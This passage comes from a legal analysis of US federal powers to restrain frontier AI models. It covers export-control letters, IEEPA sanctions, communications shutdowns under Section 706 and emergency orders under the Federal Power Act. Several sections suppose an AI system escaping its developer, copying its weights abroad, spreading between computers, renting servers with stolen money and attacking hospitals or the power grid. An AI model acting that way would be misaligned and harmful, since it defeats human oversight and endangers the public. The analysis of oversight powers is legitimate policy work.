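But Commerce may use it only for technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational through an interagency process with public notice and comment. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had completed the required process and, if not, what authority he had to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard.

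Kessler acknowledged in July that there had been no interagency review. He said none was required because is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. His reasoning is sound for a letter under section 744.22 but weak for section 4817, which makes the interagency process part of identifying the technology.

Neither provision, therefore, fully supports the order on its own. Section 744.22 lets Commerce impose controls quickly by letter but covers only a limited group of countries. Section 4817 could support worldwide controls, but only after a process that Commerce seems to have skipped. The government could argue that the two provisions support each other, but a skeptical judge might respond that Commerce had to satisfy at least one of them completely.

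Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and better than the one behind the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic. thezvi, who is not a lawyer, guesses that Anthropic would probably have won if a judge had reached the merits. The argument about remote use gives the company a good chance, but ECRA limits court review, so a victory is far from certain.

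### The suit by Legion LegalTech

Anthropic did not sue. It was negotiating with the administration and already fighting the supply-chain risk designation in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for attorneys, challenged the order instead. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada.

Legion, which had been building its products with Fable 5, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to vacate the order and block its enforcement, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA and other statutes, according to Mayer Brown and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not recover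 ground lost to competitors while the model was unavailable.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. No judge ruled on whether a model is a controlled item or whether remote use is an export. Commerce can therefore make the same claims again, and the next company to receive a letter will have no decision on either question to cite.

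The timing favored the government because Commerce's controls lasted only 18 days. In the steel seizure case, which moved very fast, the district judge ruled 22 days after Truman's order. A court can grant a temporary restraining order sooner, but judges are reluctant to block a national security order before seeing the government's evidence.

### Private letters or public rules

Critics in both parties objected to regulating AI by private letter. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

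Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. In its June 12 statement, it argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases by all leading developers if the same standard were applied to everyone. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA is exempt, a company could normally ask a court to strike down a decision that treated it differently from its competitors for no good reason.

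Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could take a more orderly approach by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export list for items that BIS has not yet classified. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a license. This would take longer than sending a letter, but Commerce could do the work before the next crisis.

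The government could publish a rule and still use letters in emergencies. If attackers were using a new model to shut down hospitals, officials could not reasonably wait for a rule. The case for letters is much weaker when the danger is a jailbreak and experts disagree about how significant it is.

### Why a power over foreigners stopped an American model

The order restricted the model by setting a condition that a public service could not meet. The Commerce Department did not have to show that anyone had misused the model, find that computing power was scarce, or write an allocation plan, as it might have to under the Defense Production Act.

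A developer that verified its users could defeat the strategy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies nationality checks as something companies now need to consider. If a developer required proof of citizenship or permanent residence, and its business customers verified their own employees, it could obey an identical letter by suspending only its foreign accounts. The model would remain available to Americans, including any who wanted to use it for an attack.

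The checks would be expensive, and many users would dislike giving identity documents to a chatbot company, but losing a product for 18 days is also expensive. The more often Commerce uses letters like this one, the more reason developers have to build the checks, which would make such letters ineffective as a restraint.

Export law is also poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally. If every employee with access were a US citizen or permanent resident, the company would not be releasing anything to a foreign person. Officials could bar foreign researchers from an internal model, which could slow a laboratory that depends on them. But Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The remaining staff could keep training and running the model and using it to develop its successor.

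The limits of export law would matter most if a developer lost control of a system in its own data center. Officials would want to order the company to shut the system down, but export law only lets them restrict who receives it. If the system copied its weights to a server abroad, that might count as an export, though a license requirement would not bring the copy back.

Commerce would have even less power over a model whose weights are already public. The EAR generally do not cover published software and technology, and a letter to an American developer would not affect a Chinese one. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that had led Commerce to take Fable 5 offline.

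## Sanctions and trade bans against foreign actors

A president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against a Chinese developer, or against foreign hackers who had copied an American model. The Act lets the president freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to do business with them. Unlike export law, it does not require officials to show that a model is a controlled item. But Congress limited the Act to foreign threats and foreign property, and exempted most information.

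### How IEEPA works

The text of U.S. Congress' *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) takes the president through three steps:

1. He declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or substantially from abroad, to national security, foreign policy or the economy. He cannot reuse an old declaration for a new threat.
2. He immediately sends Congress a report explaining the threat, the actions he will take and the countries they affect. The Act also tells him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance," but he does not need its consent.
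3. He, or an agency acting for him, issues orders about property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest."

The orders can cover almost anything people under US jurisdiction might do with such property, including using, moving, importing or paying for it. The most common order is a block, which leaves the foreign owner with legal title but bars anyone under US jurisdiction from dealing with the property without a license from the Treasury Department.

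Suppose a foreign criminal group has paid a cloud company in Virginia $6 million in advance for the use of AI chips, and is running a stolen American model on them to break into hospital networks. If Treasury blocked the group's property, the company would have to cut off the group's access immediately and hold the unspent money in a frozen account instead of refunding it. Officials could demand the group's account records. If the company complied in good faith, the Act would protect it from a lawsuit by the group.

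If the company kept serving the group, it could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $6 million contract, that would be $12 million. Anyone who willfully broke the order could face the same maximum fine and prison term as under ECRA.

Officials might not know in the first days who was behind an attack. Since 2001, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act has let them block property while they investigate, so they could freeze a foreign group's account on suspicion. If the group later sued, the government could show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the group.

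The president can take ownership of property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or "has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals." Even then, he can take only the property of foreigners who he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi government money. The Act does not define an attack, and the word "armed" applies only to hostilities, so the government could argue that a foreign cyberattack on hospitals counts as an attack. This power would not let the president take ownership of the American company whose model the attackers had stolen.

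### The exception for information

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly," the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994, making clear that it applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission." The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news wire feeds. Another exception protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

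The main test of these exceptions came in 2020. On August 6, President Trump signed orders under IEEPA against two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat. In September, the Commerce Department issued lists of banned transactions. American app stores could no longer offer the apps or their updates, and American companies would have to stop hosting them and carrying their traffic.

Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on TikTok on September 27, hours before it was due to start, and blocked the other restrictions in December. The government had argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not users' videos. Nichols answered that the exception also covers indirect regulation, and that the ban's purpose was to stop Americans from sharing material on TikTok. In Philadelphia, Judge Wendy Beetlestone reached a similar conclusion in a suit by three people who made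 TikTok videos for a living.

In San Francisco, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat ban on a different ground. She found that it raised serious First Amendment questions because many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app. Users of a Chinese AI model would find that argument harder to make, since they could switch to another model.

All of these were preliminary rulings by trial judges. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, before an appeals court decided whether the judges were right. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The exception in IEEPA limits only the president's use of that Act, so it did not prevent Congress from passing the TikTok law.

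### Whether downloadable model weights are information

If a Chinese laboratory posted its model weights online and the president forbade Americans to download them, a challenger would argue that the weights are a file of numbers, and that Congress protected information in every format and expressly left its list of examples incomplete. The government would reply that the examples are all things people read, watch or listen to, while weights are useful because a computer runs them. A chemistry textbook and a model that explains chemistry both contain information, but the model can also write working attack code on request.

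The TikTok rulings offer the challenger limited help because the judges protected an app that carried videos and messages between people in different countries. Once a model is downloaded, it writes its answers on the user's own computer, and nothing else has to cross the border. The challenger would therefore have to persuade the court that the weights themselves are information.

The exception does not protect exports that the government already controls under certain parts of older export law. This limit covers only exports, so it would not support a ban on bringing a Chinese model into the country. It would also do little to stop an American company from publishing its weights, since published software is mostly outside the export rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, even Biden's rule on model weights, which Commerce formally repealed in November 2026, applied only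 to certain "closed-weight" models.

A judge would probably block a ban on downloading published weights, at least temporarily, because the exception is worded very broadly and the First Amendment also weighs against such a ban. The government would have a better chance of defending a ban on a Chinese company's paid chatbot. Treasury's sanctions rules have long excluded from this exception any material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot writes its answers only after the customer asks for them.

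Even if a court applied the exception and let Americans keep downloading the Chinese laboratory's models, the president could still freeze the laboratory's American bank accounts and forbid Americans to sell it chips or invest in it.

### What the tariff ruling changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The case depended on the words "regulate" and "importation," which appear 16 words apart in the Act. Trump argued that the power to regulate the importation of foreign property included the power to charge a duty on it.

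Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, noted that the Act uses nine verbs to describe the president's powers, including "investigate," "block," "compel" and "prohibit," and does not mention tariffs or duties. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not point to any other statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The Act lets the president regulate exports as well as imports, so if "regulate" covered taxes, the Act would unconstitutionally authorize export taxes.

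Roberts described the nine verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce," such as by blocking imports or prohibiting transactions. The Court expressly declined to say how far the power to regulate imports goes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, pointed out that neither the challengers nor the majority disputed the president's power to impose quotas or even a total embargo on a country. He thought it made no sense to allow those and forbid a tariff.

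After an AI attack, a president could still freeze a foreign developer's assets, ban its products (subject to the exception for information) or forbid Americans to sell it computing power. He could not use IEEPA to charge a duty on imported AI chips. He would also have trouble using it to make foreign AI companies buy a license if the fee was meant to raise money.

Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, and refused the government's request to exempt emergency statutes from it. They counted it against the government that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years. A president who tried to use IEEPA to run an American AI laboratory would face the same objection.

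The case also shows that an unlawful order can stay in effect for months. The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but stays of the lower courts' decisions kept them in effect until the Supreme Court's ruling (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Importers therefore kept paying them for about nine months. TikTok's users, by contrast, won their case before the ban took effect. An AI company challenging an order could not be sure that the courts would block it that early.

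### Orders a president could use immediately

A president would not always need to declare a new emergency. Several existing orders under IEEPA cover foreign hackers and foreign technology, and officials can apply them to new targets as long as the emergencies they are based on remain in force.

President Obama's Executive Order 13694, from April 2015, is the basis for cyber sanctions. It lets Treasury sanction people responsible for serious cyberattacks that come from abroad, such as attacks on the computers that run critical infrastructure. It also covers the theft of trade secrets for profit and foreign companies that knowingly use secrets someone else stole. Treasury could sanction both the hackers who stole a developer's model weights and a foreign company that knowingly ran them. In June 2025 Trump limited the order to foreign persons, so Treasury cannot use it against an American who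 misuses a model.

Treasury can add a name to its sanctions list in a day once it has the evidence. But sanctions work by threatening people with losses, and a group with no American money and no American suppliers has little to lose. Sanctions would do nothing to a system that was spreading by itself. If such a system was renting servers with stolen money, officials would have to find a foreign person or foreign property behind the accounts before imposing sanctions.

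Trump signed the second order, Executive Order 13873, in May 2019 to protect the supply chain for technology that Americans buy and use. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology that a "foreign adversary" controls or that comes from a company under the adversary's jurisdiction, if the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce's rules name China and Russia among the adversaries. In June 2024, Commerce used the order to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling software to Americans, and gave it until late September to stop sending updates to existing customers.

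Commerce could use the same procedure against a Chinese AI service in American hospitals. It would normally have to make an initial finding and let the company respond before making a final decision, which would be too slow for the first week of an attack. The order is also based on IEEPA, so the exception for information applies to it. Trump's 2020 action against TikTok relied on the emergency declared in this order, and courts still blocked it under that exception.

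Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also provided for special measures, under which Commerce could restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners or for customers in a particular country. These measures would be useful against a foreign attacker who was running a stolen model on rented chips in the United States.

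But cloud companies did not have to verify anyone until Commerce finished the rules. It proposed them in January 2024, three years after the order, and had not finalized them when Biden left office a year later. Without identity checks, a cloud company may not know which account belongs to a foreign attacker who signed up through a Delaware shell company. Blocking the attacker's property then does little until investigators find the account.

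### The power-grid emergency of August 2026

Trump used the same basic design on August 26, 2026, when he declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the network of large power plants and high-voltage lines that supplies local utilities. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) cites IEEPA as its authority.

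Executive Order 14420 addresses the threat that foreign-made equipment could contain hidden ways for outsiders to reach American energy systems. Officials can prohibit Americans from buying, importing, transferring or installing such equipment and its software when they find a significant national security risk (The IT Nerd, 2026, *White House order targets foreign-made equipment and software in U.S. power grid*). The energy secretary makes this decision and can forbid transactions with foreign entities judged to be security risks (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*).

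A president could copy this order for AI with few changes. The president would name foreign AI models in critical infrastructure as the threat, ban hospitals and utilities from installing them, and let a cabinet secretary decide which models were too risky. The declaration would take effect immediately, but the detailed rules would take months to write. Under the existing order, the Energy Department has 120 days, until December 24, to write its rules.

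The order may also apply to equipment that utilities already own, which the department could require them to replace, Miller (2026) reports in *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*. This is legally harder than banning a new purchase. Once a utility has paid for a Chinese transformer and installed it, the manufacturer may no longer have any interest in it, and IEEPA would then give the president no power over it. A maintenance contract or software license would give the government a basis for claiming that the manufacturer still has an interest. The same problem arises with a Chinese AI model that an American company has already downloaded.

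### Cutting foreign companies off from chips

Commerce can also act against foreign companies under ordinary export law. Anyone supplying certain items to the foreign individuals and companies on its Entity List needs a license. LawAI notes that in December 2022 Commerce added major AI chip companies with close ties to the Chinese military and defense industry. A listing is milder than a block under IEEPA because it does not freeze a company's money or stop it from selling to Americans.

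A listed company may try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025, Commerce issued a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it soon suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless Commerce extended it, according to the Federal Register.

Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced American chips could also get around the controls by renting them over the internet from data centers in other countries. Commerce moved to stop this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. A company now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent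 is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores a little over 15,800. A data center could therefore rent about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a license, but not 800. Commerce adds up the chips in data centers that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting its chips between two connected buildings.

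The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data center supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Losing access to the next generation of chips would seriously harm most data centers. Commerce also says it may put foreigners who help evade the rule on the Entity List. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

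Commerce attached the license to the chip, which mostly avoided the question of whether remote use is itself an export. Its June order against Anthropic's models had left that question open. The rule's legal basis is less certain for data centers that bought their chips lawfully and later took on Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of Commerce's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements "significant but contestable."

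Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule meant to close off remote access through data centers in third countries. Commerce put the rule into effect the day it was published and is taking public comments afterward, so the department could act quickly in a crisis if officials had a draft ready. The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the United States. The president would need to use IEEPA to restrict such rentals, probably through the 2021 order on cloud customers.

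### How far IEEPA reaches inside the United States

IEEPA binds Americans as well as foreigners, since an order blocking assets would be useless if American banks could ignore it. But the threat must come in substantial part from abroad, and orders about property can cover only property in which a foreigner has an interest. These conditions make the Act poorly suited to restraining an American developer.

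If a model escaped its developer's control in California and damaged American hospitals without foreign involvement, the president would have no foreign threat to declare an emergency over. He might still argue that the real threat is China, which could copy the model or exploit the confusion. Courts have been very reluctant to question such declarations, and in the tariff case the government argued that courts cannot review them at all. The Supreme Court decided the case without settling that question.

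Even if a judge accepted the declaration, the president could not use it to stop a training run in the developer's own data center. He could forbid the developer to serve foreign customers, because they have an interest in their contracts. That could force the developer to take the model offline for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Under IEEPA, the government would not have to argue over whether a model is an export item, but the developer could claim the exception for information for every answer its model sends abroad.

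Foreign investment in an American laboratory would not give the president much more power over the company. Suppose a foreign investment fund owns 8 percent of the laboratory. If the fund was part of a foreign threat, the president could freeze its shares and stop it from voting them or receiving dividends. A shareholder does not normally own a company's property, so freezing the shares would not usually freeze the laboratory's model weights. Similarly, Treasury treats a company as blocked because of its owners only if blocked persons hold at least half of it.

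The government could cite the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity whose assets Treasury froze after the September 11 attacks. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the freeze because foreigners had a beneficial interest in the charity's money, even though an American corporation legally owned it. But the charity collected that money to spend on people abroad, whereas an AI company does not hold its model weights for the benefit of one foreign shareholder. If any foreign shareholding were enough, nearly every large public company in the country would meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest.

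The hardest case is an American cloud company that downloads a Chinese model and sells access to it on its own chips. The threat could well be foreign, for example if the Chinese developer had hidden a backdoor in the model. But the developer may receive no payment and have no access to the servers. Its remaining interest might be its copyright and license terms. The license for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. The government could argue that even a right this small counts as "any interest."

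A 2024 ruling on Tornado Cash suggests how a court might treat sanctions on a foreign AI model whose weights are public. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. Treasury used the cyber sanctions order against it after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. A federal appeals court held that Treasury could not block the service's core programs because nobody could alter them or keep anyone from using them, so they were not property. A Chinese developer likewise cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. But it can sue a company that violates its license, which gives the government a better argument than it had against Tornado Cash. If the developer had given up all its rights in the model, the president would have very little to block.

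## Closing networks and cutting electricity

Sanctions do little against an AI system that is already spreading from computer to computer, so a president might try to cut off its network connections or electricity. The main law on networks is Section 706 of the Communications Act. The president can use it to control cables, which carry most internet traffic, only during a war or the threat of one. The Federal Power Act governs electricity, but Congress wrote its emergency provisions mainly to maintain the supply.

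### What Section 706 allows

Section 706 is codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606, under the heading "War powers of President." It gives the president several powers, which apply under different conditions.

During a war in which the United States is engaged, subsection (a) lets the president order any "carrier" the Act regulates, such as a telephone company, to give priority to messages he considers essential to national defense. A carrier that complies is immune from liability for favoring those messages.

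Subsection (b) makes it illegal during a war to obstruct interstate or foreign communications by physical force or threats of force, and it lets the president use the armed forces to prevent this. Soldiers could guard a cable station under this subsection, but it probably does not cover hackers who disable the station remotely.

Subsection (c) covers radio and has the broadest trigger. After proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a "public peril or disaster," or another national emergency, the president can close any radio station, remove its equipment, or let a federal department use or control the station. Radio includes mobile phone towers and satellite links as well as broadcasters. An accident at an American AI laboratory could qualify, since a public peril does not have to involve a foreign enemy.

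Subsection (d) gives the president the same powers over facilities for wire communication, which include cables, but the president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States." The powers expire no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can end them earlier by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on legislative vetoes makes it doubtful that such a resolution would be binding.

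For both radio and wire, the president must also judge that the action is necessary for national security or defense. The section provides compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but not when it only closes one. An owner whose facility was closed would have to seek compensation under the Constitution.

A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000. An individual faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Executive Order 13618 delegates most of these powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but only once the president has issued the necessary proclamation.

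### The confusion between radio and wire

A national emergency is enough for the president to shut down broadcasters and mobile networks, but shutting down telephone or internet networks requires a proclamation of war or a threat of war. Commentators often write as if any national emergency were enough for the internet too. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), overlooked the proclamation requirement before the 2020 election in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*. He was right about broadcasters and mobile networks, but wrote that for telephone and internet networks the president needs only to invoke the interest of national security.

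A president could take over most of the internet only after a proclamation about war, but broader claims still circulate. Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026) reports a warning by David Frum, an *Atlantic* writer who worked in the George W. Bush administration, that Trump's powers over communications are so broad that "he could take over the internet."

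The president might easily meet that condition. Subsection (d) does not require Congress to have declared war, and the president decides whether there is a threat of war. Few judges would second-guess that decision if a foreign state had used AI to attack American hospitals. The condition would be harder to meet if a model had escaped from a laboratory in California, because the president would have to explain which country was threatening war.

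A president might have to decide whether to proclaim a threat of war before knowing who was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four crisis exercises that the research organization RAND ran in 2025, in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war, but that an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Proclaiming a threat of war to control American cables could make that cooperation much harder to get.

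### Whether a data center is a wire facility

The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable. The definition also covers facilities and services "incidental to such transmission." The fiber lines entering a data center and the switches that direct traffic inside it easily fit this definition, but the AI chips are much harder to classify.

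The government would argue that a model serving customers does little except receive text over a cable and send text back, so the chips are part of the communication. It could cite the 2010 Senate committee report that Wheeler quotes, in which the committee understood Section 706 to let the president take over wire communications and shut down a network. It could also cite the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), the report on the bill that became subsection (d). The committee noted that companies in other lines of business owned thousands of miles of wire, and gave this as a reason to let the president act without negotiating. The power therefore does not seem to be limited to telephone companies.

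An AI company would reply that its chips compute answers and that the transmission ends when a customer's request arrives. If being at the end of a cable made a computer a wire facility, the president could close nearly every office in the country. The 2010 report only weakly supports such a reading, because it records one committee's view of a law Congress had passed 68 years earlier. The 1941 report also said that no agency planned to take over communication systems in general, and that the president needed the power for "particular instances." After the tariff ruling, a court would probably want clearer text before letting a president close the country's data centers under a law about telegraphs and telephones.

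The definition could cover some cloud services but not others. A service that delivers email or video calls for its customers is close to what the definition describes, while one that rents out chips for training is not. A model's programming interface, through which other companies' software sends it requests, fits poorly because it is software. The statute describes closing a facility or station and removing its "apparatus and equipment," which suggests a physical place.

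The president could still cut off access to the interface indirectly, by closing the network equipment where the fiber enters the data center. Customers could then no longer use the model, and a system inside could no longer attack anyone over those lines. But the chips would keep running, so a developer could continue a training run if its data was already in the building. Section 706 is therefore better suited to isolating a system than to stopping it.

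Government lawyers might try the radio power instead, because it does not require a threat of war. Subsection (c) mentions "devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations," and every computer emits some. But the president can close only radio stations and devices suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added that language in 1951 because an enemy might use such signals to navigate. The clause on government use or control refers to "any such station or device," and lawyers might argue that this covers servers. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make the separate limits on the wire power almost pointless.

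### How presidents have used these powers

The largest government takeover of American communications happened before Section 706 existed. On July 16, 1918, Congress authorized President Wilson to take control of the telegraph, telephone, marine cable and radio systems for the rest of the First World War. Six days later Wilson proclaimed that he was taking over every telegraph and telephone system in the country, effective at midnight on July 31. He put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge, but the companies' managers and employees kept the systems running. He took over the marine cables on November 2, nine days before the armistice.

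The 1918 law lapsed after the war. Congress gave the president the radio power in the Communications Act of 1934. On December 10, 1941, President Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations and priority for communications. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. President Truman revoked Roosevelt's order in 1947. Section 706 has therefore had some use in wartime, but no president appears to have used it to close or take over the internet or any large part of it.

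Courts were very deferential to Wilson. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review a claim that the president had abused a power Congress had given him. A government lawyer would certainly cite that case after an AI attack. But it concerned a law that expressly named telephone systems, during a war that Congress had declared. It would not help much in deciding whether a data center is a wire facility, because that question is about whether the president has the power at all.

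### Slowing traffic instead of stopping it

Most writing on Section 706 is about shutdowns. Matthew Conaty, a crisis communications researcher who has worked for the FCC, thinks the priority power in subsection (a) could be more dangerous. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, he warns that a president could use it to degrade online platforms he considered hostile, or slow the data centers that power them.

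Conaty's main concern is that the Act does not define "war." The FCC's rules circularly define a wartime emergency as an event that permits the president to use his war powers under Section 706. Cyberattacks add to the problem because it is often hard to say when one amounts to war. He also points out that the FCC has repeatedly tried to treat internet providers as carriers, which would bring them under the subsection. A federal appeals court rejected the latest attempt in January 2025, so for now the government would struggle to use the priority power on ordinary broadband service.

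Priority would be a weak restraint on an AI developer even if the subsection did apply. The president can put essential messages first, but the text does not expressly authorize him to slow any other messages he chooses. Suppose a data center's connection carries 100 gigabits per second and the government needs priority for 10. The developer's customers could still use the other 90 and might not notice any difference. To cut off access to the model, officials would have to claim they needed nearly the whole connection.

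The power is more useful for mobilization. If an AI attack flooded the networks with traffic, the president could make carriers deliver instructions to hospitals and power companies first. But the United States would have to be at war, because subsection (a), unlike subsection (d), does not cover a threat of war.

Conaty wants Congress to tie the definition of war to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into hostilities. He also proposes a ban on censorship and a fast route to the federal appeals court in Washington. These changes would hardly hinder a president who only wanted to give emergency messages priority.

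### The 2020 attempt to narrow the law

In 2020 Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced the Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act. It would have allowed shutdowns only in response to imminent and specific threats to human life or national security. The president would have had to notify Congress promptly, and a shutdown would have ended soon afterward unless Congress voted to continue it. Senator Rand Paul introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act the same year, which would have taken away the president's shutdown power.

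Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2021. The notes in the U.S. Code record no substantive change to Section 706 since 1951.

An AI attack that was disabling hospitals would probably have met the test in the Eshoo bill. The bill's deadline would have mattered more, because officials would have had to persuade Congress to continue the shutdown while still working out what had happened.

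### Emergency orders over electricity

The Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary two emergency powers. The older one, section 202(c), dates from 1935 and applies during a war, or when the secretary finds an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes." The secretary can then order temporary connections between power systems, and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity he thinks will best meet the emergency. He does not have to give notice or hold a hearing, so he could issue an order within hours.

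Trump's Energy Department has used this kind of authority aggressively. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how Trump directed the department to use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to keep utilities from retiring old coal plants. Klass and Owen argue that this has increased the president's role in running the grid at the expense of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the expert agency Congress put in charge of electricity markets and reliability. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also used section 202(c) to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers.

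These orders show that the department is willing to interpret "emergency" broadly. But all of them were meant to make more electricity available, which is the section's purpose.

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. Before the energy secretary can use it, the president must identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The term covers a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that has seriously disrupted, or is about to disrupt, critical parts of the power system. The secretary can then order whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the system's reliability. He can give orders to the users of critical electric infrastructure as well as its owners and operators, so he might be able to give orders directly to a large data center. An order lasts up to 15 days, and he can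 extend it if the president finds that the emergency is continuing.

### When the grid is not in danger

If an AI system in a Virginia data center were attacking power plants, section 215A would give the secretary a strong basis for ordering the local utility to disconnect the building, because doing so would protect the grid. The secretary could probably also do this if the attack were about to succeed.

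If the same system were attacking only hospitals, section 215A would not apply, even if many lives were at risk. The secretary would have to use section 202(c) and argue that the attack was an emergency from "other causes" and that the power to order the delivery of electricity includes the power to stop it.

Both arguments are weak. The phrase "other causes" comes at the end of a list of problems with electricity supply, and courts usually read such a phrase in light of the list. The section authorizes connections but has no provision for disconnecting a customer. Suppose the data center uses 300 megawatts. In a shortage, the secretary could order the utility to deliver that electricity to homes and hospitals instead. Without a shortage, nobody else needs the 300 megawatts, so the order would have no purpose connected with supply.

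A war would allow the government to invoke section 202(c) without any shortage, but it would not add a power to disconnect customers. The emergency that Trump declared over the bulk-power system in August 2026 does not add that power either, because it concerns foreign equipment.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be to seek a court order, which takes time.

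The best argument for stretching the law is that a judge is unlikely to restore power to a machine that is killing hospital patients. Even if that is right, a utility would have to decide whether to obey the order before any judge ruled. Its lawyers would worry that the order might be invalid, and that obeying it would cut off a paying customer and perhaps hundreds of other businesses with servers in the same building.

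### Whether a shutdown would work

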